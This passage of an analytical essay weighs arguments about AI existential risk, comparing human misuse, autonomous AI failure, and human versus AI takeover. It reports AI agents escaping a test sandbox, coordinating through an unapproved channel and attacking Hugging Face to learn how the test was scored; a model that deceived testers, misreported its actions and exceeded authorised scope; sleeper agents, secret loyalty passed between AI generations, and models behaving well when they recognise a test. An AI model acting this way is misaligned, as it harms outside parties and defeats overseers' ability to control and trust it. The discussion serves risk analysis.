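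Killing everyone would take a complicated plan that countered everything people did to save themselves. Huemer thinks a program without desires could find such a plan only by a freak accident. He contrasts this with the failure of a self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her six seconds earlier but did not recognise her as a person in time. The car failed to brake, but it did not change course to follow her when she moved.

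The weak step in the argument is the one about accidents. A reader commented that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, already tries to win without being conscious. Its training favoured moves that beat a resisting opponent, so it reliably finds a way to win even when few lines of play would work, whether or not it literally wants anything. Training an AI to complete long tasks could likewise make it good at getting around people who stand in the way.

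Huemer also doubts that a hostile AI could win. Magnus Carlsen, the leading human player, would lose to AlphaZero on equal terms, but Huemer claims that Carlsen would win every game if the program started without a knight, and that people can give themselves a similar advantage over any machine they build. The chess example is weaker now, since versions of the program Leela that specialise in playing without a knight have beaten grandmasters in fast games. People start with large advantages over AI, but they can give them up, for instance by connecting a system to banks and power stations before they understand it.

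Huemer fears people most. He thinks that if a cheap and widely available technology could end humanity, somebody would use it on purpose. Even if a superintelligent AI had good safety features, people could disable them. This is a strong argument for work against misuse, but it assumes that effective safety features already exist. Huemer is glad that researchers are working on AI safety, because even a small chance of extinction is worth reducing.

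Many people who fear AI accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a mind far more intelligent than Einstein's might care only about making paperclips. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson accepted that such a mind was possible but thought it would be difficult to produce. He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and pointed to the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted better scientists.

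These examples are all human, as Aaronson acknowledged. Children usually start with some capacity for sympathy, which education can extend, but nobody knows whether anything similar happens in a machine. The war is also only one case. Even if he is right that intelligence tends to improve goals, the tendency might be too weak to rely on.

Two years later, Aaronson had moved some way towards the Orthodox. His *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) commented on the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He was still much less confident of disaster than they were, and suspected practical obstacles would slow a machine takeover. But by then AI systems had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned. Aaronson wrote that he should have changed his mind sooner, and that governments needed to be more cautious.

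### Whether people would give a machine power

Arvind Narayanan, one of Lazar's co-authors, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor developed a more systematic view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness helps safety, because people will give a system control over important things only after it has worked reliably on less important ones. They argue that a system that would wreck the world to make paperclips, because it took its instructions too literally, would also do badly at ordering office supplies, so nobody would put it in charge of a factory. They accept that competition can make companies reckless, but they think markets and regulators often punish recklessness.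 With self-driving cars, for example, Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents, while the more careful Waymo expanded.

They would also put most defences against misuse outside the model. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is an advertisement or part of a fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud, and a bank can stop the payment. For autonomous systems, they favour familiar controls such as monitoring, limits on access and ways of shutting a system down.

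Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for AI systems that fail at small jobs first, but less well for one that does small jobs perfectly and behaves differently when the stakes are high, since its good record would be poor evidence of how it would behave then. They treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem that testing can help to solve, and they may be right, but someone would still have to do that work.

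### Power, whoever holds it

Nielsen fears the power that superintelligence would give to whoever holds it. His example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Some of its members tried to bring about the end of the world. Their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people, and a historian Nielsen cites writes that the police found enough nerve agent to kill over four million. Nielsen worries that superintelligent AI would make groups like this far more competent.

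Developers can train their systems to refuse such people, but Nielsen doesn't expect the refusals to hold. Armies and many open-source developers will want systems without restrictions, and removing the restrictions from a published model can be cheap. He worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. If they exist, AI that speeds up science may find them sooner, whether or not the AI stays under control.

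Nielsen has two complaints about the attention given to rogue AI. The first is that people who find a machine takeover implausible tend to conclude that AI poses no existential risk at all. The second is that people who find it plausible often work on alignment, which makes AI more attractive to customers and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. His example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product.

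Nielsen's view differs from the one that blames human frailty because it implies that ordinary improvements in human behaviour won't be enough. Suppose one person in 100 million would destroy humanity if they could. That makes 80 people in a world of 8 billion, and a programme that reformed nine-tenths of them would leave eight. If any one of the eight could succeed, better schools and kinder institutions would not make the world safe. Nielsen would put more effort into governance and defensive technology, preferably outside the AI companies.

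Nielsen goes too far if he means that it never matters who has the power. A threat of prison may frighten a cult's suppliers, but it will probably not deter an AI system that cannot be imprisoned in any sense that matters to it. Nielsen accepts that alignment work reduces some risks, so his disagreement with alignment researchers is about its overall effect.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the argument from interviews and opinion pieces, and they don't attribute all of it to any one person. Their paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), later appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*.

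In this argument, human frailties are the ordinary limitations of people. Some are physical, such as slow reactions, and some are mental, such as limited knowledge, bias and forgetfulness. Others are moral, such as selfishness and recklessness. Organisations have frailties too. A designer may use poor training data, a user may trust a system too much, and a regulator may listen only to the companies.

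In simpler words, the argument is:

1. AI poses an existential risk only where there is human frailty.
2. If so, people can minimise or mitigate the risk by minimising or mitigating the relevant frailties.
3. So people can minimise or mitigate the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to work on these frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

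The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on those scenarios. It follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The fourth premise is hard to deny, since careless engineers and weak regulators do harm with every technology, but the others are easier to dispute.

### Whether every disaster involves frailty

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. They imagine researchers in different places who each publish something harmless, but whose results combine into something dangerous. None of them needs to have been foolish or selfish. AI systems may also do some of the research, in which case people might not make every important decision.

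A defender can reply that these cases still involve frailty, because the researchers should have talked to each other and whoever handed the research to machines should have supervised it. Swoboda and colleagues see some merit in this but object that one could say the same about any harm from any technology by tracing the decisions back far enough. The premise would then be true, but we would learn nothing about AI from it.

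The broad definition of frailty makes this problem hard to avoid, because it includes limited knowledge. The Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and in 1954 two of them broke up in the air because repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. The designers had tested the cabin at well above its normal pressure, but they didn't understand how quickly the metal would fatigue. On the broad definition, frailty caused the crashes, because the designers' ignorance was a human limitation. But to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know how the metal had failed.

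The broad definition also counts honest mistakes as frailty, so the argument gives no reason to put malice and indifference first. If frailty instead means only moral failings such as greed, cruelty and recklessness, the first premise makes a real claim, but it is probably false. A careful company can overlook a dangerous aim, and managers can contribute to gradual disempowerment, without having any of these failings.

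### Whether people can become careful enough

The second premise is hasty, because removing something a disaster needs isn't always a good way to prevent the disaster. A house fire needs oxygen, but fire brigades don't protect a town by reducing the oxygen in its air. Even if every AI disaster needed human frailty, reducing frailty might be a slow or expensive way to prevent one.

Some frailties are limits rather than faults. A supervisor who can check 200 of a system's actions in a day can't check 200,000 by being more conscientious. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who argue that people's physical and mental limits will prevent them from monitoring AGI adequately. A company could have other AI systems do the checking, but it would then need to know whether it could trust them.

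Human judgement is also limited. Swoboda and colleagues observe that leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. They add that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent AI. If so, people can't rely on learning to be careful from their mistakes, as airlines did. Smaller failures may come first and provide some practice, but they may not teach people how to prevent one that would end human control.

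Many of the same writers trust people to step in before anything terrible happens. The essay in Noema describes natural checkpoints at which researchers can reduce the danger. Swoboda and colleagues read the essay as arguing that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would have a reason to preserve them. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then a leading figure at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, though mainly about malicious use.

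This view is hard to reconcile with a low opinion of human conduct. If people are so careless and greedy that they are the main danger, they may also be too careless to notice a problem and too greedy to switch off a profitable system. Swoboda and colleagues are more confident in checkpoints before a superintelligence exists than in later ones, because a superintelligence could manipulate people and find its own resources. But the early checkpoints require companies and governments to hold back while they are competing, which is when human frailty matters most.

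### Whether reducing frailty requires studying the machines

The fifth premise has the largest gap. Even if frailty is behind every danger from AI and people can reduce it, somebody still has to find out which frailties matter and what to do about them. Swoboda and colleagues think this may require studying the scenarios that the argument would set aside.

To stop reckless releases, for example, a regulator has to know which releases are reckless. If a system might hide its aims during a test, the regulator needs a test that would reveal this, and developing one is research on misaligned AI. Similarly, after the Comet airliner crashes, investigators dealt with the designers' ignorance by studying how the metal failed. They put a whole cabin in a tank of water and changed the pressure repeatedly until it burst.

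Swoboda and colleagues argue that anyone who claims there isn't enough money for both kinds of work has to show it. They accept that dealing with familiar human limitations would reduce many serious risks from AI, and that regulators should take this seriously. They reject only the further claim that little other work is necessary, and the example of testing shows why they are right to reject it.

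### The separate claim about distraction

People often combine the argument from frailty with the claim that talk about extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The two are independent. Someone can fear that terrorists will use AI to cause extinction, or care most about a present harm that nobody intended.

The distraction claim has serious defenders. Jecker (2024) argues that existential risk grabs headlines and so draws attention away from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need governing.

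Swoboda and colleagues break down the claim that talk about existential risk draws attention away from present harm. Such talk supposedly does so by attracting investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, helping companies keep the discussion on the future, and leading politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

They find little evidence for most of this. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, usually by downplaying the dangers. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

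California shows that politicians can deal with present harms while they debate future ones. It doesn't rule out trade-offs between the two, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so a company with one safety team would have to choose which to work on.

In the survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce people's worry about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. But reading a few headlines in a survey is different from seeing years of news coverage, and the experiments measured concern, not how a parliament uses its time or a foundation spends its money.

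### Misuse and undirected attacks in 2025 and 2026

For a long time, the frailty argument had an advantage because people were already misusing AI, while harm by autonomous AI was mostly hypothetical. Three sets of events have changed that.

The first was misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude models to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people intervened at only four to six important points in each operation. Anthropic is the only source for these figures.

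Human attackers chose the targets and deceived the system about what the work was for. The campaign counts as misuse because they set its aim, even though the system did most of the work by itself. It also supports Huemer's worry that people will get around safety features, and Nielsen's that AI will make hostile groups more competent.

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and some of them broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose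 seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

People made serious mistakes here. OpenAI gave the agents a hacking task and failed to keep them isolated. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Schmidt had asked whether people wouldn't notice. People did notice, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

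A person gave the agents a task and the opportunity to attack, but the agents chose Hugging Face as their target and organised themselves without being told to. The attack therefore meets the definition of autonomous-system risk on a small scale, because it did real harm to an outside company and no person directed it.

Anthropic's disclosure later that month is harder to classify. According to Anadolu Agency, three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as far back as April. The misconfiguration was a human error, and the testers wanted the models to attack something. If the models took the organisations to be part of the test, they were pursuing the aim they had been given. If a model had good evidence that a target was real and carried on anyway, something was also wrong with its aims.

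These events refute the claim that harm by autonomous AI is only hypothetical. They also count against Huemer's argument that a machine without desires would do harm only by failing, as the Uber car did. The agents at Hugging Face took a long series of coordinated steps, and we can explain the damage without deciding whether they were conscious. But the attacks don't show that a machine could disempower humanity, which would take far more than breaking into a company.

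Defenders of the frailty argument can fairly argue that better human work would have prevented both OpenAI's and Anthropic's breaches, because the agents couldn't have reached anyone if the tests had been properly isolated. Isolation and monitoring are also among the ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Their expectation that machines will get power only after earning trust is harder to defend, because nobody had given the agents any authority over Hugging Face.

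The investigation also shows why the fifth premise fails. An engineer who looked only for human mistakes would have found the faulty isolation and repaired it. But METR had to study the agents' messages and reasoning to learn that hundreds of them had cooperated and what goals they seemed to be pursuing. A company that knows this can watch for cooperation between agents in its next test, even where its isolation appears to be working.

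Counting these incidents can't show whether misuse or autonomous action is more common. Companies disclose only some of what they find, and they seldom report individually on a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write letters. The two kinds of harm are also easy to miss, for different reasons. A careful spy tries to look like an ordinary customer, while an agent inside a test may leave a complete record that nobody reads until another company reports a break-in.

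## Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

A forecast of a takeover gives only its probability, but the outcome could vary widely. A dictator might let billions of people live comfortably as long as nobody challenged him, or he might torture his enemies for centuries. An AI system might kill everyone, or it might treat people well while it used the rest of the solar system for its own projects.

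The size of the loss therefore needs a separate estimate. Suppose an AI takeover has a 10 percent chance of happening and would destroy half the value of humanity's future, while a human takeover has a 5 percent chance and would destroy all of it. The expected loss is the same in both cases, at 5 percent of the future's value (0.10 × 0.5 and 0.05 × 1), but someone who compared only the probabilities would think the AI takeover twice as important.

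Malice may matter more when comparing takeovers than when comparing equal harms, because a ruler who hates people may cause more deaths and more pain than one who doesn't. Even if a killer's hatred hardly makes a given death worse, it can still increase the size of the loss, which is separate from the cause weight.

### How a small group could seize power

Even dictators need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their decrees, and workers to keep the economy running. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if AI made those people unnecessary. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how very advanced AI might change the world. The paper considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

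In one of their scenarios, an army rushes to replace soldiers with robots because it fears a rival power. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots may then carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused.

A system's loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems. He could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him without anyone else knowing, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including systems that an army later buys. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

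A few people might also seize power by keeping the most capable AI systems for themselves. Once AI can do AI research, the leading company may pull far ahead of its competitors, and its executives could claim sole access to its systems, citing security. They might use the systems to design new weapons or to hack an army's existing robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

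After the coup, the leader could replace even his closest allies with AI. Forethought warns that he might stay in power indefinitely and, if his country was far ahead in AI, gain control of the rest of the world too.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about their study, call the danger of a few people using AI to seize power comparable in importance to an AI takeover but much more neglected. Both would happen in nearly the same steps. People build superhuman AI, and it seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned or for the few people who control it.

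A human takeover can also turn into an AI takeover. A general might stage a coup with an AI system that only pretends to be loyal, and rule until the system no longer needs him. It would be hard to say exactly when the AI had taken over.

### Davidson's comparison

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a separate research note that he calls rough, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would have a less bad outcome than a human takeover.

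He first compares the average character of AIs and people. The AI models of early 2025 seemed to him more patient, honest and selfless than people, and he thinks their training explains why. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still often does. Developers try to reward a model only for behaving well, and they can watch it far more closely than any parent can watch a child.

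Davidson notes that this may not hold for future models, which will probably spend much more of their training on tasks such as writing software, with a program scoring the results. That kind of training rewards a drive to make steady progress, or an aversion to running late. An AI that took over with such drives might use most of the future for things of no value to anyone. He still expects these models to keep some concern for people, because developers will also keep training them to be helpful and honest.

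He also thinks an AI ruler would be more competent. A person might catastrophically bungle a threat or a commitment, while an AI capable of taking over would probably avoid errors that large. He considers this very important, though he accepts that a dictator who followed an AI's advice could do as well. But competence helps only if the ruler's goals are good enough. An AI that wanted to fill the planet with server farms would do more harm if it were competent.

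### Who would seize power

Davidson compares the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would seize it. Comparing the average person with the average AI may be a mistake, because most people would never try to rule the world.

An invented example shows how much this can change. Suppose each person and each possible AI system has a score for moral quality, and the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. People have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. AI systems have a mean of 1, because they are better on average, and a spread of 3, because nobody knows much about what they will be like.

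Now suppose only those who score below −1 would seize power. About 16 percent of people and 25 percent of AI systems fall below that line. Within this group, the people average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. An AI takeover would then be worse, even though AI systems are better on average.

Very low scores are more common among AI systems than among people because the AI scores vary widely. A score of −5 is two standard deviations below the AI mean, so about one system in 44 scores that low or lower. The same score is five standard deviations below the human mean, so only about one person in 3.5 million does.

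The table gives the average score of those who seize power under several assumptions, all of them invented.

| Assumption | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing power is unrelated to quality | 0 | 1 |
| Only those below −1 seize power | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Only those below −1 do, and AI has a spread of 1 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Only people below −3 and AI below −1 do | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Only people below −1 do, but any AI might | −1.5 | 1 |

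If the line is at −1 for both humans and AIs, an AI takeover comes out worse once the AI spread is above about 1.25. If values don't affect who seizes power, the spread makes no difference, and which takeover is worse depends only on the means. So the result depends mainly on how strongly bad values are linked to seizing power.

Davidson drew a graph with a cut-off like the one at −1, then objected to it. He thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their respect for the law and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. In an AI, the most important part of this restraint is corrigibility, which means letting people correct it or switch it off. An AI that badly wanted to cure every disease but lacked this restraint might take over to do it. On this view, an AI takeover would show that corrigibility training had failed, but would be weaker evidence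 that the AI had bad values.

Suppose a third of takeovers happen because the one who seizes power scores below −1, and the rest happen regardless of quality. The average quality of those who seize power is then about −0.5 for people and −0.3 for AI, so an AI takeover is slightly less bad. If the share is half instead of a third, the averages are about −0.8 and −0.9, so an AI takeover is slightly worse. The two are equally bad when the share is about 44 percent.

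The share may differ between human and AI takeovers. Davidson suspects that the people who would seize the world are unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, while an AI might do it only because it lacks restraint. The last row of the table shows an extreme version of this difference, and it favours AI by a wide margin.

There is some evidence that failings also occur together in AI. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. After this training, its answers to questions unrelated to code sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humanity. If failures of restraint and values usually come from the same faults in training, we could infer more about an AI's values from its takeover than Davidson supposes.

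### Whether training makes AI good or only makes it act well

Davidson posted the note on the forum LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Several readers disputed his view of how good AIs' values would be on average more than his view of how the AIs that take over would differ from that average. One thought he was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, since the difficulty of alignment affects both the chance of an AI takeover and the values of the AI that takes over.

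Another reader explained why it might be hard. A system that is clever enough to know that kindness earns reward will act kindly during training, whatever its goals. Training couldn't distinguish a kind system from one waiting for a chance to act otherwise, because it would reward the same behaviour in both. This reader already expected very capable systems to have more or less random goals, so he would learn almost nothing new about them from a takeover. In the invented example, his starting mean for AI would be much lower than 1.

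Davidson doubts that an AI's goals would be alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and machines learn, so an AI would at least care about things people can recognise. A critic objected that trained systems often end up with goals quite different from those their trainers intended. Someone else replied that this shows an AI can learn the wrong goal, not that people would find the goal incomprehensible. The critic accepted the point. In simple cases, researchers can usually work out what a system has learned, for example that it identifies rulers instead of tumours. The critic expected this to become harder as systems grow more complex, but admitted to having no strong evidence.

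But it is not very reassuring that we could understand the goal. We could also understand the goal of filling the universe with rulers, and such a universe would be worthless.

Readers also argued about whether a model that acts kindly is kind. One compared Claude, Anthropic's model, to a character in a play, since a different instruction can make the same system play a villain. Another answered that the word "role" is meaningless if someone plays the role in every relevant situation. That seems right for situations the model has faced. But no model and almost no person has ever held total power, so their past behavior can't include the situation that matters most.

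### What happened to the premise in 2026

Davidson wrote about the models of early 2025, and the evidence since then is mixed. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, and that in some of them it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, though the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them.

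The model also went beyond what users had authorised. It could continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Yet it had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the job is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits.

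This is close to what Davidson feared from training models on tasks. A drive to finish the job made the model more useful and may also have made it worse at respecting limits. This case is evidence against his premise that models are more honest than people, or at least a reason not to rely on that premise for future models. Like the attacks by OpenAI's agents in July, it is also evidence against expecting restraint from models.

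None of it shows cruelty. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions more than 50 cases in which OpenAI's agents posted users' images to photo-sharing websites. A person who did that might be malicious, but an agent may only have needed somewhere to put a file. So the evidence weakens Davidson's claim about honesty more than his claim that AI is less likely than people to be sadistic.

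Earlier the same month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. If one model improves on its predecessor and the next one is worse, developers can't yet predict the character of the models they build. In the invented example, that unpredictability is a reason to keep the AI widely distributed.

The shelving also supports Davidson in one way, because OpenAI tested the model and found the problem before release. Nobody can test a presidential candidate in thousands of simulated crises before they take office. But the tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way outside them, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated.

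### Malevolent rulers

Even if people and AI systems had equally good values on average, human rulers might still cause the very worst outcomes. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, look at four traits that tend to occur together: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They call people with very high levels of some of these traits malevolent. This is broader than strict malice, because a narcissist may not want anyone to suffer.

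Althaus and Baumann's main examples of malevolent leaders are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler watched the film again and again. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people may be more common among leaders than in the general population, partly because such people tend to crave power.

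The historical evidence is weaker than these examples suggest, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader who caused a catastrophe, and extreme ideologies or political instability may explain the catastrophes better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders increase the broad risks they list, such as war between great powers.

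Modern dictators have also been limited by rivals, subordinates and their own mortality, and a world ruler might escape all three. If a sadist had AI that obeyed him and technology that kept him alive, nobody could restrain him. Althaus and Baumann regard this as an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

Elsewhere, Baumann divides s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental suffering is a by-product of something else an agent wants, as when animals suffer on factory farms because people want cheap meat. Agential suffering is suffering that an agent wants to cause, for example out of sadism or revenge. Natural suffering, such as that of wild animals, happens without any agent.

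A cruel dictator is the obvious source of agential suffering, and Davidson agrees that this is a reason to fear people more. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would not cause pain for its own sake. It might still cause incidental suffering, for instance by running vast numbers of simulated minds as workers or test subjects, if such minds can suffer. It might also learn from people to make threats and carry them out, a danger Althaus and Baumann list. An AI takeover could therefore still lead to terrible suffering, but it seems to lack the most direct cause, a ruler who wants others to suffer.

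Davidson also gives a reason for hope about human rulers. Ruthless people often hurt others to get something, such as money or safety from rivals, and someone who already ruled the world would have less to gain that way. This applies to a man who is ruthless because he is ambitious, but not to one who enjoys watching the film of the hangings.

Malevolent people could also make an AI takeover more likely. They tend to take more risks, so one who ran an AI company might ignore signs that its systems were misaligned. They can be hard to detect because most psychological tests for malevolence are interviews or questionnaires, in which a clever person can lie, much as a model can behave well when it recognises a test.

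### What an empty future would lose

How much a small chance of a sadistic ruler matters depends on how much worse his rule would be than a future that contains nothing of value. Suppose a good future has a value of 100 and an empty one a value of 0. If the sadist's rule would have a value of −10, the loss relative to the good future would be 110, only a tenth more than the loss of 100 from an empty future. If his rule would have a value of −1,000, the loss would be 1,100, eleven times the loss from an empty future.

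Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a human takeover has a 90 percent chance of producing a mediocre future worth 40 and a 10 percent chance of producing the cruel one. An AI takeover has a 40 percent chance of producing a future worth 60 and a 60 percent chance of producing an empty one worth 0, so its expected value is 24. If the cruel future is the milder one, worth −10, the human takeover has an expected value of 36 − 1 = 35, which is better than the AI takeover. If it is the more extreme one, worth −1,000, the human takeover has an expected value of 36 − 100 = −64, which is far worse.

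People who think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness will find the second case more plausible, so they have the best reason to fear human rulers. People who care mostly about the good a long future could contain will worry nearly as much about an AI that wasted that future. In their view, a ruler who kept a few billion people happy on Earth and left everything else unused might lose almost as much of that good as a tyrant would.

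Some readers of Davidson's note doubted that a dictator's cruelty would reach very far. One argued that power-seeking people seldom have strong preferences about other galaxies, so life might be worst near the dictator and fairly good elsewhere. Another replied that many people have ugly views about how everyone should live, and that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might take all the energy he could reach. The disagreement seems hard to settle because no ruler has ever had power beyond Earth.

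### Whether distrust of AI values extends to people

Carlsmith asks in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) whether the usual reason for distrusting AI values is also a reason for distrusting other people's. He uses "atheism" to mean a refusal to trust in powers outside oneself.

He starts from Yudkowsky's view that human values are fragile. If a powerful AI shared all of our values except our dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience repeated forever. The argument is that two goals can lead to similar actions in ordinary cases and very different ones in extreme cases. Someone who wants his guests to be happy and someone who wants them to smile will plan much the same party, but with unlimited power the second might wire everybody's face into a smile.

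This argument also applies to humans. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible may give to the same charities as one who wants only to minimise suffering. With unlimited power, though, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might leave it empty. Carlsmith says some of his friends would be content with endless bliss in a simulation, an outcome Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. The goals of selfish people conflict even more plainly, since each wants the best things for himself.

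Taken far enough, this argument would lead a person to trust only himself with the future, and perhaps only himself as he is today, because reading a book might change him. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks very many people would do much better with the future than an AI whose only goal was making paperclips. But someone who uses fragility to argue against an AI takeover has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to a human takeover.

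A human takeover might be better than an AI takeover because people have similar brains and bodies, and nearly all of them care about friendship and pleasure. These similarities may be enough to make an ordinary person's rule much better than an empty future, but nobody has shown that they are. If roughly similar values are enough, an AI trained on a great deal of human writing might have them too. If the values must match exactly, either takeover would lose nearly everything of value, and which was worse would matter much less than how likely each was.

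Carlsmith suggests that power is part of the problem. People with very different values live together because laws, rivals and mutual dependence limit what each of them can do, so they never find out what their neighbours would do as dictators. A reader of the essay added that it isn't bad for most of us that the world has 8 billion people instead of 800 million, although each extra person has slightly different values and reduces our share of power. Differences in values become much more dangerous when one agent no longer needs anybody else.

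A balance of power isn't enough to protect people if hardly any of the power belongs to anyone who cares about them. A hundred AI systems that kept one another in check might still agree to divide up the farmland among themselves.

### Survival and the chance to recover

The best argument for preferring a human takeover may be that people would probably survive it. As one of Davidson's critics observed, almost no competent person wants human extinction, while an AI with the wrong aims might cause it as a side effect.

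One reader answered that history can't confirm that a human tyrant would spare most people, because conquerors have always needed followers. The reader thought Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced everyone with AI systems he preferred. The critic replied that most of what people want beyond food and comfort, such as being loved or feared, comes from other people, and that a tyrant wants subjects who can admire him. The reader predicted that AI companions would satisfy a tyrant just as well, since developers could make them funnier, friendlier and braver than any person.

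Survival matters partly because a bad government can end. The critic considered a harsh dictatorship far better than extinction, since its people might one day have a better life. A dictator can also die or change his mind, and his children may be kinder, whereas an AI that had taken over might keep the same goals forever.

This advantage depends on how much the dictator uses AI to secure his rule. If he still relies on human soldiers and officials, they may eventually turn against him, as they have against many other dictators. If he has replaced them all with AI systems that will keep enforcing his wishes after he dies, his death would change very little, and people would have about as much chance of recovering from his takeover as from one by a misaligned AI that kept them alive.

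## Dividing effort between misuse and autonomous failure

Strategic hazards, such as burglars, adapt to the defences against them, while the probabilities of random hazards, such as lightning, don't depend on those defences. A new lock on one house may send a burglar to the house next door, but a lightning rod doesn't make lightning more likely to strike there. This difference affects how much good each unit of effort does, whatever one thinks about the moral importance of malice.

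### Defending against chance and against an opponent

Suppose a government has two medicine stores and a budget of 2 to protect them. Losing the first would cost 100 and losing the second would cost 50. Spending *x* on a store multiplies its loss by *e^(−x)*, so spending 1 cuts the loss to about 37 percent of what it was, and spending 2 cuts it to about 14 percent.

If a random hazard will strike the first store with probability 0.1 or the second with probability 0.9, the expected loss is:

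*0.1 × 100 × e^(−x₁) + 0.9 × 50 × e^(−x₂)*

The first term starts at 10 and the second at 45, so the government should begin with the second store and continue until the two terms are equal, when a little more money would save the same amount at either store. It should therefore spend about 0.25 on the first store and 1.75 on the second.

Now suppose an attacker can see the defences and will strike whichever store would lose more. The old probabilities no longer matter. The government does best by making the two losses equal, so that *100 × e^(−x₁) = 50 × e^(−x₂)*, which means spending about 1.35 on the first store and 0.65 on the second.

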